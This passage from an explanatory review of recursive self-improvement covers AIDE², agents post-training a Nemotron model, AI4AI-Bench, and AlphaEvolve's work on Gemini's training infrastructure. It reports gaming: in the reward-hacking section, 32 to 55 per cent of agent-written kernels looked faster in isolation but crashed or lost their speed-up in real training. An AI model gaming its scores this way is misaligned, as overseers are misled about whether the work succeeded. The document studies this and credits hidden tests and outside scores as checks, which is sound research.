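The improvements carry over to other models. With a budget of $20 a run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while the far more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original. The original scaffold did worse partly because 48 of its runs in this experiment stopped early when the prompt exceeded the model's input limit. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the new scaffold.

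### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. An outer loop that selects for high scores could easily produce agents that are good at it, so Srikanth and colleagues tested for it on a type of task not used in selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernels to train real models. They counted a kernel as a reward hack if it had looked at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half its speed-up in training.

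The rate was 55 per cent for AIDE₀, 39 per cent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 per cent for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39 per cent for the human-tuned agent. The test had 38 cases, so the final agent failed in 12 and the human-tuned agent in 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall from 21 failures for AIDE₀ to 12 for AIDE₈₅ is more convincing. A failure isn't proof of intent, since an agent can write a kernel that works only in isolation without trying to cheat.

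Private grading plausibly reduced the hacking, because it gave no credit for rewrites that only raised public scores. The Chinese technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, concludes that hidden tests and private scores generally work better than instructions not to cheat. The AIDE² results can't settle that, because AIDE₈₅ also added to every request for code a reminder that private data would decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites reduced the hacking.

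### Recursion or one good search?

The same outer-loop agent wrote every edit, and the accepted versions changed only what it edited. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes such loops, including its own, as recursive over the artifact and not over its author. The fixed-author control for the Darwin Gödel Machine had the same structure. The eight-day run can't qualify as recursive gain under Sunehag's definition, because the improved agents contributed to their successors only as material to be edited.

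A chain of edits might achieve more than a search for one good edit, even if the author of the edits doesn't improve. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* shows how to check this. A coding model wrote skills for a simulated robot and repaired them after failures. The repaired version beat one written from scratch in all eight controlled campaigns, but when the comparison allowed for picking the best of several fresh attempts, repair won five campaigns and lost three. Most of the advantage came from inheriting the previous version, and feedback on its failures added a little.

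A similar control for AIDE² would be to make 99 separate rewrites of AIDE₀ and keep the best. If one of them reached a grade of 0.778, building each version on the last would have added nothing. A single rewrite seems unlikely to reach that grade, because AIDE₈₅ combines several separate mechanisms, but only running the control would show how much building on earlier versions contributes.

### Putting an improved agent in charge

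In what they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues used an improved agent, AIDE₄₇, to do the rewriting. They put it in the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and the human-tuned agent there for another three. In all six runs, the first agent to be rewritten was AIDE₄₇. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-tuned agent.

AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-tuned agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because each agent had three runs. The comparison does show that an evolved agent can run the loop without obvious harm. The final grades were similar, possibly because both agents had nearly exhausted what these tasks and this frozen model allow. In that case, the number of steps would be a better measure of skill than the final grade.

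There was no strong reason to expect AIDE₄₇ to be better at rewriting agents, since the loop had selected it for its research, not its rewrites. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's own score correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with the quality of its modified descendants. A score pooled over its descendants correlated more strongly (0.63 to 0.78).

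Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco claims Level 1, but not Level 2, on the company's own scale of self-improvement, and quotes the company as saying "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". iCompaas' *RSI Lab* reproduces the scale. At Level 0, a system improves itself more slowly than people could. At Level 1, it improves itself more efficiently than people do by hand. At Level 2, it becomes better at improving, and at Level 3, the gains keep growing on constant effort. The held-out results support much of the Level 1 claim, but a full comparison of efficiency would also need to count the resources used in both efforts, including the human work that went into the outer loop.

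### Testing the improver

Luo and colleagues, who survey self-improving robots, propose a stricter pair of tests. They distinguish a learner, the procedure that teaches it, and the improver that revises the procedure. For a robot that keeps dropping objects, the improver might be a program that rewrites the reward used in training. If the robot grasps better after training, the learner has improved. If the revised reward trains identical robots better than the old one did, the procedure has improved too. Neither result shows that the improver has got better at writing rewards.

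To find that out, experimenters compare an improver that keeps its knowledge from earlier repairs with the same improver without it. Both receive the same new failures, tools and budget, and each writes a training procedure. The procedures then train matched learners, and a test that neither improver can alter scores the results. Write J(I) for the score that improver I achieves in this way, I₀ for the improver without the knowledge and I₁ for the improver with it. The first test requires

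J(I₁) > J(I₀)

In the second test, I₁ revises itself twice from the same starting point and the same new records of repairs. It writes one revision, I₂, with its earlier knowledge available, and another, C, with that knowledge withheld. The test requires

J(I₂) > J(I₁) and J(I₂) > J(C)

Suppose I₁ scores 0.73 and both revisions, I₂ and C, score 0.75. Revising the improver has helped, but the knowledge from earlier repairs has not, since the improver could write an equally good revision without it. If I₂ instead scores 0.78 and C still scores 0.75, the earlier knowledge has contributed to the improver's own improvement.

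In AIDE², the programs for each task correspond to the learners, the inner agent to the procedure and the outer-loop agent to the improver. The seven accepted rewrites and the held-out results therefore show a better procedure. The knowledge to test is the record of earlier rewrites and their grades. It is text, so experimenters can withhold it without changing anything else, which would be much harder if the knowledge were in a model's weights. They would need four versions of the outer-loop agent:

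| Outer-loop agent | How to make it | What it has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the record | The original code, with no access to the 99 earlier rewrites | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| With the record | The same code, with access to them | The agent without the record |
| Revised without the record | The agent with the record rewrites its own code while the record is hidden | Nothing; this is the control |
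| Revised with the record | The same agent rewrites its own code while the record is available | The agent with the record and the control |

Each version would then rewrite the same research agent on the same budget, working from failures on new kinds of task, and the experimenters would compare the resulting agents on private scores. AIDE₈₅ would be a better starting agent than AIDE₀, because with AIDE₀ an outer-loop agent could copy the successful search policy from the record. Luo and colleagues count retrieving an old patch as reuse, not as better repair.

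Unlike this design, the ignition test swapped one whole agent for another, so even a clear win would not have shown whether knowledge from earlier repairs was responsible. It also differed in using the tasks on which the loop had selected AIDE₄₇. If anything, that should have favoured AIDE₄₇, so the lack of a higher final grade is a little more informative.

The main obstacle is the number of rewrites required. The ignition test used 300, which would have taken about 24 days at the pace of the main run if its runs had been done one after another. Testing four outer-loop agents with three runs each would require 600 rewrites, and three runs were already too few. Halving the uncertainty would require four times as many runs.

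Luo and colleagues collect several cheaper comparisons of this kind that other groups have run on software agents. In *Hyperagents*, the median score on a simulated robot task was 0.372 when the improver could rewrite itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed, with five runs of each. SpecRSI trained its improver on completed searches, then tested the old and new improvers on the same starting system. The system gained 5.7 points with the old improver and 6.9 with the new one, though training costs were not always equal. In VERSE, an improver that revised itself and tested its edits by running them scored 41.05 per cent on unseen programming tasks, against 39.20 per cent for a fixed improver and 39.81 per cent for one that had the tests but did not revise itself. Each of these three figures comes from a single run. Without the tests, self-revision never produced a scaffold that beat the original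 on validation.

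## Agents that run a model's training

In AIDE², the language models stayed frozen while an agent improved the software around them. An agent can also change a model's weights by doing the job of the researchers who train it. It chooses the data and settings, starts the training runs and decides which results to keep. When models trained on problems they had written themselves, people still designed the training procedure.

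Most of this work concerns post-training, in which developers take a model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further for particular tasks. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoTrainess* that, besides writing code, the agent has to plan a series of experiments, build suitable data, keep long training jobs stable, test intermediate versions of the model and keep track of everything over many hours.

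### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had agents post-train an NVIDIA Nemotron model with 30 billion weights over several weeks. Their target was a public contest in which everyone trained this same model to solve logic puzzles. Entrants could submit only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model (NVIDIA, *Lessons From the Leaderboard*).

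People prepared a starting folder with the base model, a working recipe for the data and training, and the evaluation code. At the start of each round, eight worker agents each get a copy of this folder. One worker runs the unchanged recipe to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explore one kind of change, such as a different data mix or training schedule. They edit the recipe, launch training jobs, fix failures and test the saved versions of the model.

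A collector agent then summarises the eight reports and looks up the contest scores. A "meta agent" uses this summary to rewrite the search policy, a document that lists which settings the next workers should start from, what they should explore and which dead ends they should avoid. The workers have no other memory of earlier rounds. The meta agent follows a "constitution", a set of rules that it can read but not change.

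An earlier version imitated a human team, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation building on each other's unfinished work. Shi and colleagues report that it failed because unnoticed variations accumulated alongside the intended changes, which made recipes impossible to compare. Starting every trial from the same folder avoids this.

| Round | Development score | Contest score | Main approach |
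|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | The recipe that people wrote |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Schedule, optimiser settings, adapter size |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining earlier gains, measuring noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Raising the development score in the weakest domain |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the data, choosing saved versions by a reweighted score |

### How the two scores came apart

The development score is the model's accuracy on the loop's own test puzzles, while the contest score comes from puzzles that NVIDIA kept hidden. The two rose together for two rounds. In the third, workers raised accuracy on equation puzzles from about 0.65, where it had long been stuck, to as much as 0.82. The overall development score rose to 0.93 or 0.94, but the contest score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. In a follow-up trial, a worker gave equation puzzles less weight in training. Development accuracy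 on them fell, but the contest score did not.

The meta agent concluded that equation puzzles were not limiting the contest score, and it changed the search policy. In round 4 the workers looked for changes that might lower the development score but raise the contest score. They reduced the share of overrepresented domains and treated any gain in the raw development score as unreliable until the contest score confirmed it. The development score fell to 0.89 and the contest score rose to 0.86.

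Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery by the loop, which they say changed what counted as evidence. That is a little generous, because people had already anticipated this kind of failure. Under the constitution, the contest score ranked above the development score, and the meta agent had to use the gap between them as a warning. The agents worked out where the failure had occurred and what to try instead. Without the contest scores, they would probably have recorded round 3 as their greatest success.

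The evidence for the gap is much stronger than the evidence for the remedy. Patel (2026), one of the entrants, puts the hidden test at about 500 puzzles in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*. An accuracy of 0.86 on 500 puzzles has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the public leaderboard used only some of those puzzles. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the eight-point gap in round 3, but it could easily produce the one-point gain in round 4.

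Part of the gap may also come from the mix of puzzles. In Patel's breakdown, equations make up about 8 per cent of the test and cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for digits, another 9 per cent. If Shi and colleagues' equation domain covers both, the rise from 0.65 to 0.82 could have added less than three points to the contest score even if the skill had transferred perfectly. A ten-point drop on these puzzles would have lowered the contest score by about 1.6 points, which the leaderboard's noise could hide. The follow-up trial is therefore weak evidence about what was limiting the model.

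*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that changes what it measures when progress stalls, because a plateau may mean only that the current test is no longer informative. That rule would not have helped in round 3, when the misleading score was still rising. Such cases require an outside score, which the loop has to check while the inside score still looks good.

### What the contest result is worth

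On 1 June 2026, the agents' entry ranked eighth among roughly 4,000, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Others then moved ahead. According to Patel, the final leader had 0.92, 66 of the 4,355 teams had scored above 0.87, and the median was 0.85. The final ranking also used a separate, private set of puzzles, and the public scores predicted it poorly. One adapter that Patel tested had a public score of 0.856 and a private score of 0.832, while the adapter with Patel's best private score, 0.860, had a public score of only 0.844. The result shows that agents can produce a competent entry, but eighth place on that day is weak evidence that they had nearly caught up with the best people.

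Most of the score came from the starting point. An adapter that changed nothing scored 0.50 for Patel, the recipe people wrote for the agents scored 0.80, and the agents added the last six points.

Most teams stalled near 0.85, which Patel blames on the cryptarithms. A program that searches through possible digits solves 71 per cent of the main type, but models trained on written-out versions of the search solved at most 7 per cent. The winning team prepared a catalogue of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, with candidate solutions for each, and trained its model to memorise it. The model could then skip most of the search and only check a few candidates against the puzzle. The published record of the agents' four rounds contains no comparable idea, but only two of the 4,355 teams reached 0.90, so very few people had one either.

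The agents used clusters of H200 graphics chips for several weeks. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026), by a human team that finished seventh, reports a limit of 30 hours of computing per participant. This comparison leaves out the hours people spent thinking, so it doesn't show which approach used fewer resources overall.

The same system has since post-trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights. Shi and colleagues had no human entries to compare with at those sizes, and they offer these runs only as evidence that the system works at that scale.

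### The trained model never became the trainer

A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes a project in which existing frontier models did the research. The model being trained, which had 30 billion parameters, learned to solve puzzles but never planned an experiment or launched a training run. Every round started from the original base model, not from the best adapter so far, and only the search policy and a log of findings carried over.

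Sunehag's replacement test shows that the trained model is only a product of the system. Deleting every adapter after recording its results would leave the next round unchanged. Workers would try different things, however, if the policy for round 4 were replaced with the one for round 1, so the part of the system that helps to produce its successor is the policy document.

Whether this loop was closed depends on what "closed" means. A-EVO Lab reports no human interventions in the four rounds, so the loop ran without people once they had written the recipe, the evaluation code and the constitution. It was open to outside evidence, because results on NVIDIA's hidden puzzles could contradict the development score. But it was not closed in the sense that matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a model that was better at solving puzzles did not make the research more productive.

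A-EVO Lab wants to automate pre-training, post-training and the building of agent software, and then use the resulting agent to run the next round. To close this loop, the lab would have to train a model for research, replace one of the workers with it and check that it does the job better.

The search policy may have become better at directing research, but the scores can't show this. Each round used eight workers, and the contest score rose by two points in each of the first two rounds and one point in each of the last two. A swap test would be unusually easy here, because the policy is almost all that passes between rounds. Experimenters could give the first and last policies to identical workers with the same starting folder. They would need a new contest, because the later policy contains lessons about the puzzles in the old one.

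### How often agents reach the learning algorithm

Many of the changes in this campaign were to training settings and the data mix. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that the training algorithm matters more for recursive self-improvement, because every later run inherits any improvement to it. They therefore measured how often coding agents change the algorithm.

The benchmark consists of ten research projects, each with its own way of training or modifying a model. An agent has four hours and one GPU to improve the project's code, and can check a quick, approximate score any number of times. It submits only the code, which the researchers run from scratch for up to twelve hours. A fixed program then scores the resulting model by a measure the agent could not compute. The researchers run the original code in the same way for comparison.

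To average over ten different measures, Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. For a result x that beats the original code's result b, where x* is the best possible value, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (x* − b)

Matching the original code therefore earns 0.1. In one task, the agent removes most of a language model's weights while trying to preserve its ability to predict text. The formula uses the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. The original code reaches a perplexity of 53.4, and a perfect predictor would reach 1. A submission that reaches 16.2 has covered 30 per cent of the logarithmic distance from 53.4 to 1 and scores 0.37.

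Six systems in 29 configurations scored 0.166 on average. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original code to the optimum. In 124 of 290 attempts, the result was worse than the original code. But the scale makes the successes look small, because no model can predict ordinary text perfectly and nobody knows how close to the optimum a better algorithm could get.

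Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what the submissions changed. Of the 263 with a classifiable change, 141 changed only how the training ran, for example its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned: the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), the source of feedback, the update rule or the data. The second group averaged 0.226, and the first averaged 0.126.

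Part of that difference comes from one task, in which a model learns to solve the box-pushing game Sokoban. Without it, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. The stronger systems also changed the learning procedure more often, so the comparison doesn't show how much a weak system would gain by doing the same.

Agents made more ambitious changes at higher reasoning settings. The share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8 per cent at the lowest setting to 64 per cent at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Only the GPT-5.6 models had the lowest setting, but their own mean rose by a similar amount, from 0.094 to 0.204. For these models, the median cost of a four-hour session rose from $1.69 to $34.60, excluding the graphics chips.

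The best submissions often replaced the method. In Sokoban, the agents with perfect scores dropped the project's reinforcement learning, generated boards with the best move marked at every step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. In the weight-removal task, one agent added two stages of retraining and reduced perplexity to about 13. These changes affect how a model learns, but they apply known techniques. Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents recover a competent standard method and do not yet design a better one.

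### Where researchers keep control

A Chinese team found a similar division of labour when it trained a language model with 7 billion weights from scratch, with agents helping at every stage from data to deployment (*ZGCM-1*, 2026). Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy in eleven kinds of work, on a scale from L1 to L5. At L2, AI carries out procedures that people specify. At L3, it adapts routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At L4, it plans and repeats experiments by itself towards goals that people set, and at L5 it also chooses the goals.

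| Kind of work | Level the team agreed on | Range of the nine ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | L4 | L3 to L5 |
| Deployment | L4 | L2 to L4 |
| Evaluating models | L3 | L1 to L4 |
| Acquiring data | L3 | L1 to L4 |
| Designing learning algorithms | L2 | L1 to L3 |
| Designing the model's architecture | L2 | L1 to L3 |

The other five kinds of work are at L3. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5, and nobody rated either design task above L3. By the same definitions, Shi and colleagues' workers would probably be at L4, because they ran their own experiments towards a goal that people had set.

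The ratings are the opinions of people who built the system, and they range widely because those people's experiences differed. Seven of the nine rated model evaluation at L4, but the team settled on L3. The levels describe an agent's autonomy rather than its usefulness. An agent that only assists with a new learning algorithm could contribute more to the final model than one that runs a hundred routine experiments alone.

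The team used language models to help build a diagnostic test of 2,503 short questions. Consistent with the trouble with the development score, it found that models working by themselves could repeat earlier assumptions and miss errors that occurred together. People had to settle disagreements and approve important changes to the questions and scoring.

### Repeated training without lasting lessons

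In *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, Lin, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model learning to program. They tried to measure the "scientific amnesia" that Chen, Wang and Qu mention in their survey.

In each training campaign, the model learned from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Each campaign started from the previous campaign's model, whereas the Amazon agents always returned to the base model. The five competing methods for choosing the settings ranged from random choice to a small language model with a memory of past results.

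All five methods produced gains within a single campaign. The share of programming problems solved started between 6 and 19 per cent and peaked between 38 and 56 per cent. Two of the five had lost all of their gain by the end of the run.

The researchers then chained three campaigns and found that the peak score was lower in the third than in the first for four of the five methods. They later repeated the experiment with up to three runs per method.

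| How the settings were chosen | Change in the first experiment | Average change in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.062 | 0.000 |
| By a fixed, cautious schedule | +0.125 | 0.000 |
| By reusing the best settings from similar campaigns | −0.125 | +0.167 |
| By a statistical model of past results | −0.062 | −0.083 |
| By a language model with a memory | −0.062 | −0.125 |

The method that did worst in the first experiment did best in the repeat, and the repeat found no statistically significant differences between methods. The first experiment is weak evidence even for a general decline. Its scores could change only in steps of one sixteenth, and three of the four declines were a single step. The three campaigns also used easy, hard and medium problems, in that order, so scores may have been lower in the last campaign than in the first because its problems were harder.

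The experiments therefore don't establish how common scientific amnesia is. Lin and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as how often a pipeline repeats a strategy that has already failed on a similar task, and how many trials it needs to rediscover a good setting. The Amazon agents' list of dead ends is meant to reduce repeated failures. One could test this by giving the same workers the search policy with and without the list and counting how many old mistakes they repeat.

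## AlphaEvolve: improving the infrastructure that trains the model

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve affects the model less directly than Amazon's agents, which chose the data and settings for a model's training. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and some of the programs it has written now help train later versions of Gemini. A later Gemini can then power AlphaEvolve, which completes the loop. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the system and its first results.

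### How the search works

A user supplies a complete program, which may be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. Each turn has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided.
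3. Gemini proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluation function scores the new program.
5. Promising programs enter the database with their scores and can become parents.

In the 2025 version, a fast model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) proposed many edits, and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) occasionally proposed better ones. AlphaEvolve first runs new programs on small tests that need little compute. Only those that do well go on to more demanding tests, which can take around 100 hours of computing per program. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database keeps more than the current best program, and it is designed to preserve programs of different kinds.

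When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same initial program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried. On one of those problems, using only a small language model also made results worse. The second finding matters for the loop because it suggests that a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve.

During a search, AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, but the model's weights and the user's evaluation function stay fixed.

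### Four changes to Google's computers

A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. Borg, the system that assigns jobs in Google's data centres, therefore ranks the available machines for each job, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new ranking formula from the existing one. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory:

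score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms penalise imbalance. If a job needs 20 per cent of both the processors and the memory on one machine, that machine scores −2.4. If it needs 10 per cent of the processors and 40 per cent of the memory on another, that one scores −4.75, so the first is preferable. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources across Google's fleet. It had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

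AlphaEvolve's clearest effect on Gemini was to speed up a kernel that multiplies large matrices during training. The kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule had, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The faster kernel still performs the same mathematical operation. In a separate result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

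The third change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip. TPU designers verified the change and included it in an upcoming chip. However, software used later in the design process independently found the same change, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

Finally, AlphaEvolve sped up the code for attention, the core computation of most language models, by 32 per cent, and the steps around it by 15 per cent. This code ran a trained model answering users, so the change saved no training time.

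### How 23 per cent becomes 1 per cent

Suppose that one part of a job takes a share p of the total time, and that someone makes this part s times faster. The part now takes p/s, and the saving as a share of the original total is

p − p/s = p(1 − 1/s)

A kernel that is 23 per cent faster has s = 1.23 and saves about 19 per cent of its own running time. If that saving is 1 per cent of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough because the 1 per cent is rounded. The table compares such a kernel with a part that takes up half the training time.

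| Speed-up of the part | Total time saved if p = 5.3% | Total time saved if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| 2 times | 2.7% | 25% |
| 10 times | 4.8% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 5.3% | 50% |

The new kernel would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. Halving the training time would take 69 such improvements in succession, each cutting the current training time by 1 per cent. They would have to come from many parts of the training process, because speeding up the same kernel by another 23 per cent would save only about 0.8 per cent.

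The same conversion can be applied to the attention code. The two speed-ups save 24 per cent and 13 per cent of the time their own parts take, so they save between 13 and 24 per cent of the two parts' combined time. The saving for the whole model is smaller because attention is only part of its work. The scheduling figure needs no conversion because it already refers to the whole fleet, and it is equivalent to seven extra machines per thousand. But that fleet also runs Google's other services, so only some of the recovered capacity can go to AI research.

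### Measurements instead of opinions

AlphaEvolve's results on infrastructure are well grounded because the scores come from measurements. For the kernel, the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. The matrix shapes came from the kernel's users. Half of them guided the search, and the other half tested whether the new tiling rule worked on shapes outside the search. A poor choice of tiles could slow the kernel but could not make its answers wrong.

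AlphaEvolve developed the scheduling formula using a simulator and past records of Google's workloads. Engineers then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect again after deployment. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found can run the job, which limits the damage a bad formula could do.

The attention code carried more risk, because AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated instructions that engineers don't normally touch. The system compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare errors, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

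A kernel that is fast in a test can still perform worse than expected in use, as many of the AIDE² agents' kernels did. The reported effects on total training time and on the whole fleet are therefore more informative about the loop than the speed of any one part.

### What people still decide

People choose what AlphaEvolve works on. Novikov told VentureBeat (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*) that the team tries "to identify critical pieces that can be accelerated". This choice matters because, under the formula, even a large improvement to a part with a tiny p has almost no overall effect.

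People also write the evaluation function, which can be the hardest part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. And people approve what is deployed, which puts the loop in the middle of Chen, Wang and Qu's three degrees of closure.

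Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months to days, although the announcement gives the original time as "weeks". The faster kernel doesn't benefit the Gemini model that found it, because that model has already been trained. It benefits only a later model, and AlphaEvolve benefits only when that model replaces the old one. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months. Models of AI-driven growth treat this delay as a separate term.

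The compute used in a step is probably easy to recover. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. Saving 1 per cent of that frees 240,000 chip-hours. A search that tested 2,000 programs for 100 hours each would use 200,000, and timing a kernel should take far less than 100 hours. Every later run that uses the kernel gets the saving again without another search.

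### Does cheaper training count as self-improvement?

A Gemini model trained with the faster kernel should have the same abilities as one trained with the old kernel, but finish training a little sooner. Whether AlphaEvolve is a case of self-improvement depends on whether the definition requires better abilities or also counts faster training.

Genewein and colleagues would count AlphaEvolve as RSI, since their broad definition covers better code and chip designs. They also point out that a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more hardware. A laboratory can use the time it saves for a longer training run or more experiments, and either may produce a more capable model.

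A gain this small can still matter, because small gains add up. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small changes. At that rate, however, a saving of 1 per cent equals only about three days of progress.

However, the faster kernel did not make Gemini better at finding faster kernels. If Gemini helped Google negotiate a cheaper electricity contract, that would also lower the cost of training, but few people would call it self-improvement. The loop is also bounded in the sense that Chen, Wang and Qu use, and no tiling rule can save more than the 5.3 per cent of training time that the kernel originally took.

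Under Sunehag's definition, the answer depends on the system boundary and on how one counts work, as it did for the compiler that compiles itself. If the system includes the kernel and work means chip-hours, the new system can train a given model with 1 per cent less work. But recursive gain compares the work needed for successive improvements, so the advantage disappears if the next improvement is even slightly more than 1 per cent harder to achieve. If work means arithmetic operations, there may be no saving, because the kernel performs the same multiplication.

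The most useful test of whether the faster kernel contributes to recursive self-improvement is probably how Google uses the resources it saves. The kernel contributes a little if Google uses the savings to train a better model and AlphaEvolve then searches better with that model. If Google only trains the same model for less money, the lasting result is lower spending. The experiment with the small language model supports the claim that AlphaEvolve searches better with a better model, but people decide whether to use the savings to train one.

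Novikov and colleagues also suggest a more direct route, in which the next Gemini would learn from AlphaEvolve's results during training. That could change the model's abilities as well as its cost.

### Wider use in 2026

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the agent found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when it stores data. These results help Google's computers in general, and their effect on Gemini's training could be negligible or substantial.

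In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. Doubling the speed halves the training time, compared with a 1 per cent reduction for Gemini. Klarna's search could make deep changes to the model's architecture, while Google's changed one rule in one kernel. Google's specialists had probably also left less room for improvement. Klarna's model does not power AlphaEvolve, so this gain does not feed back into the loop.

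### Searching for better training algorithms

The same kind of search can also change what a model learns. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) had language models redesign GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards an answer by how far it beats the average of a group of answers to the same problem. Over 300 rounds, the system tested its candidate algorithms on a model with 4 billion weights, and ten beat GRPO. Three of those still did significantly better than GRPO in every subject tested when used to train a model with 14 billion weights.

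With the best algorithm, this larger model scored 31.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.0 per cent with GRPO. On OlympiadBench, another mathematics test, it scored 51.0 per cent, up from 45.9 per cent with GRPO. These are gains in ability, unlike the savings from a faster kernel. However, the AIME has only 30 questions and mathematics scores had guided the search, so the results in other subjects are important supporting evidence.

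Some of the novelty may be superficial. One of the new algorithms compares each answer with every other answer in its group instead of with the group's average. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the two methods give the same relative rewards. If one answer in four is right, comparison with the average gives the right answer 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, while pairwise comparison gives 1 and −⅓ before rescaling, which is the same ratio. Any gain on such problems would have to come from the rescaling or the algorithm's other changes.

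Xu and colleagues also searched for new model architectures. The best one beat DeltaNet, a human design, by 0.97 points on average, whereas Mamba2, a more recent human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. But the search did not produce low-level code tuned to the hardware, so the new architectures may run more slowly than human designs that engineers have optimised. They could therefore need the kind of kernel work that AlphaEvolve does before they bring a practical gain.

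The improvement a search finds depends heavily on the algorithm it starts from. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models evolved reinforcement learning algorithms, mostly for simulated robots. The median improvement was 39.8 per cent across 17 tasks when the search started from the researchers' own version of a standard algorithm, but 2.6 per cent across nine tasks when it started from strong public versions.

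A search can overfit its test cases even when the evaluator is exact. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that learn games with hidden information, such as poker. The evaluator calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent could gain against the learned strategy. One algorithm, which AlphaEvolve developed on four small games, achieved the best result on 15 of the 18 games in a comparison.

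The researchers then removed everything from the algorithm except three core ideas. On the four games used in the search, the simplified version was typically about six times as exploitable by a perfect opponent as the original. On the other games, it was typically about a quarter less exploitable. Much of what AlphaEvolve had added helped only on the games used in the search, and people discovered this by simplifying the algorithm.

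One of the three core ideas may be fitted to the evaluator. The algorithm's final strategy is an average over its rounds of learning, and AlphaEvolve had it ignore the first 500, exactly half of the 1,000 rounds the evaluator allowed. The comparison used the same limit, so it can't show whether 500 would also be a good choice for a longer run.

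## The AI laboratory as a single loop

AlphaEvolve's kernel and the agents that run training jobs are each one part of a company's work. A company such as Anthropic also hires researchers, buys chips and decides which experiments to run. If the system boundary includes all of this, people included, the whole laboratory is an improvement loop, because its models help its staff build better models, which the staff then use in their work.

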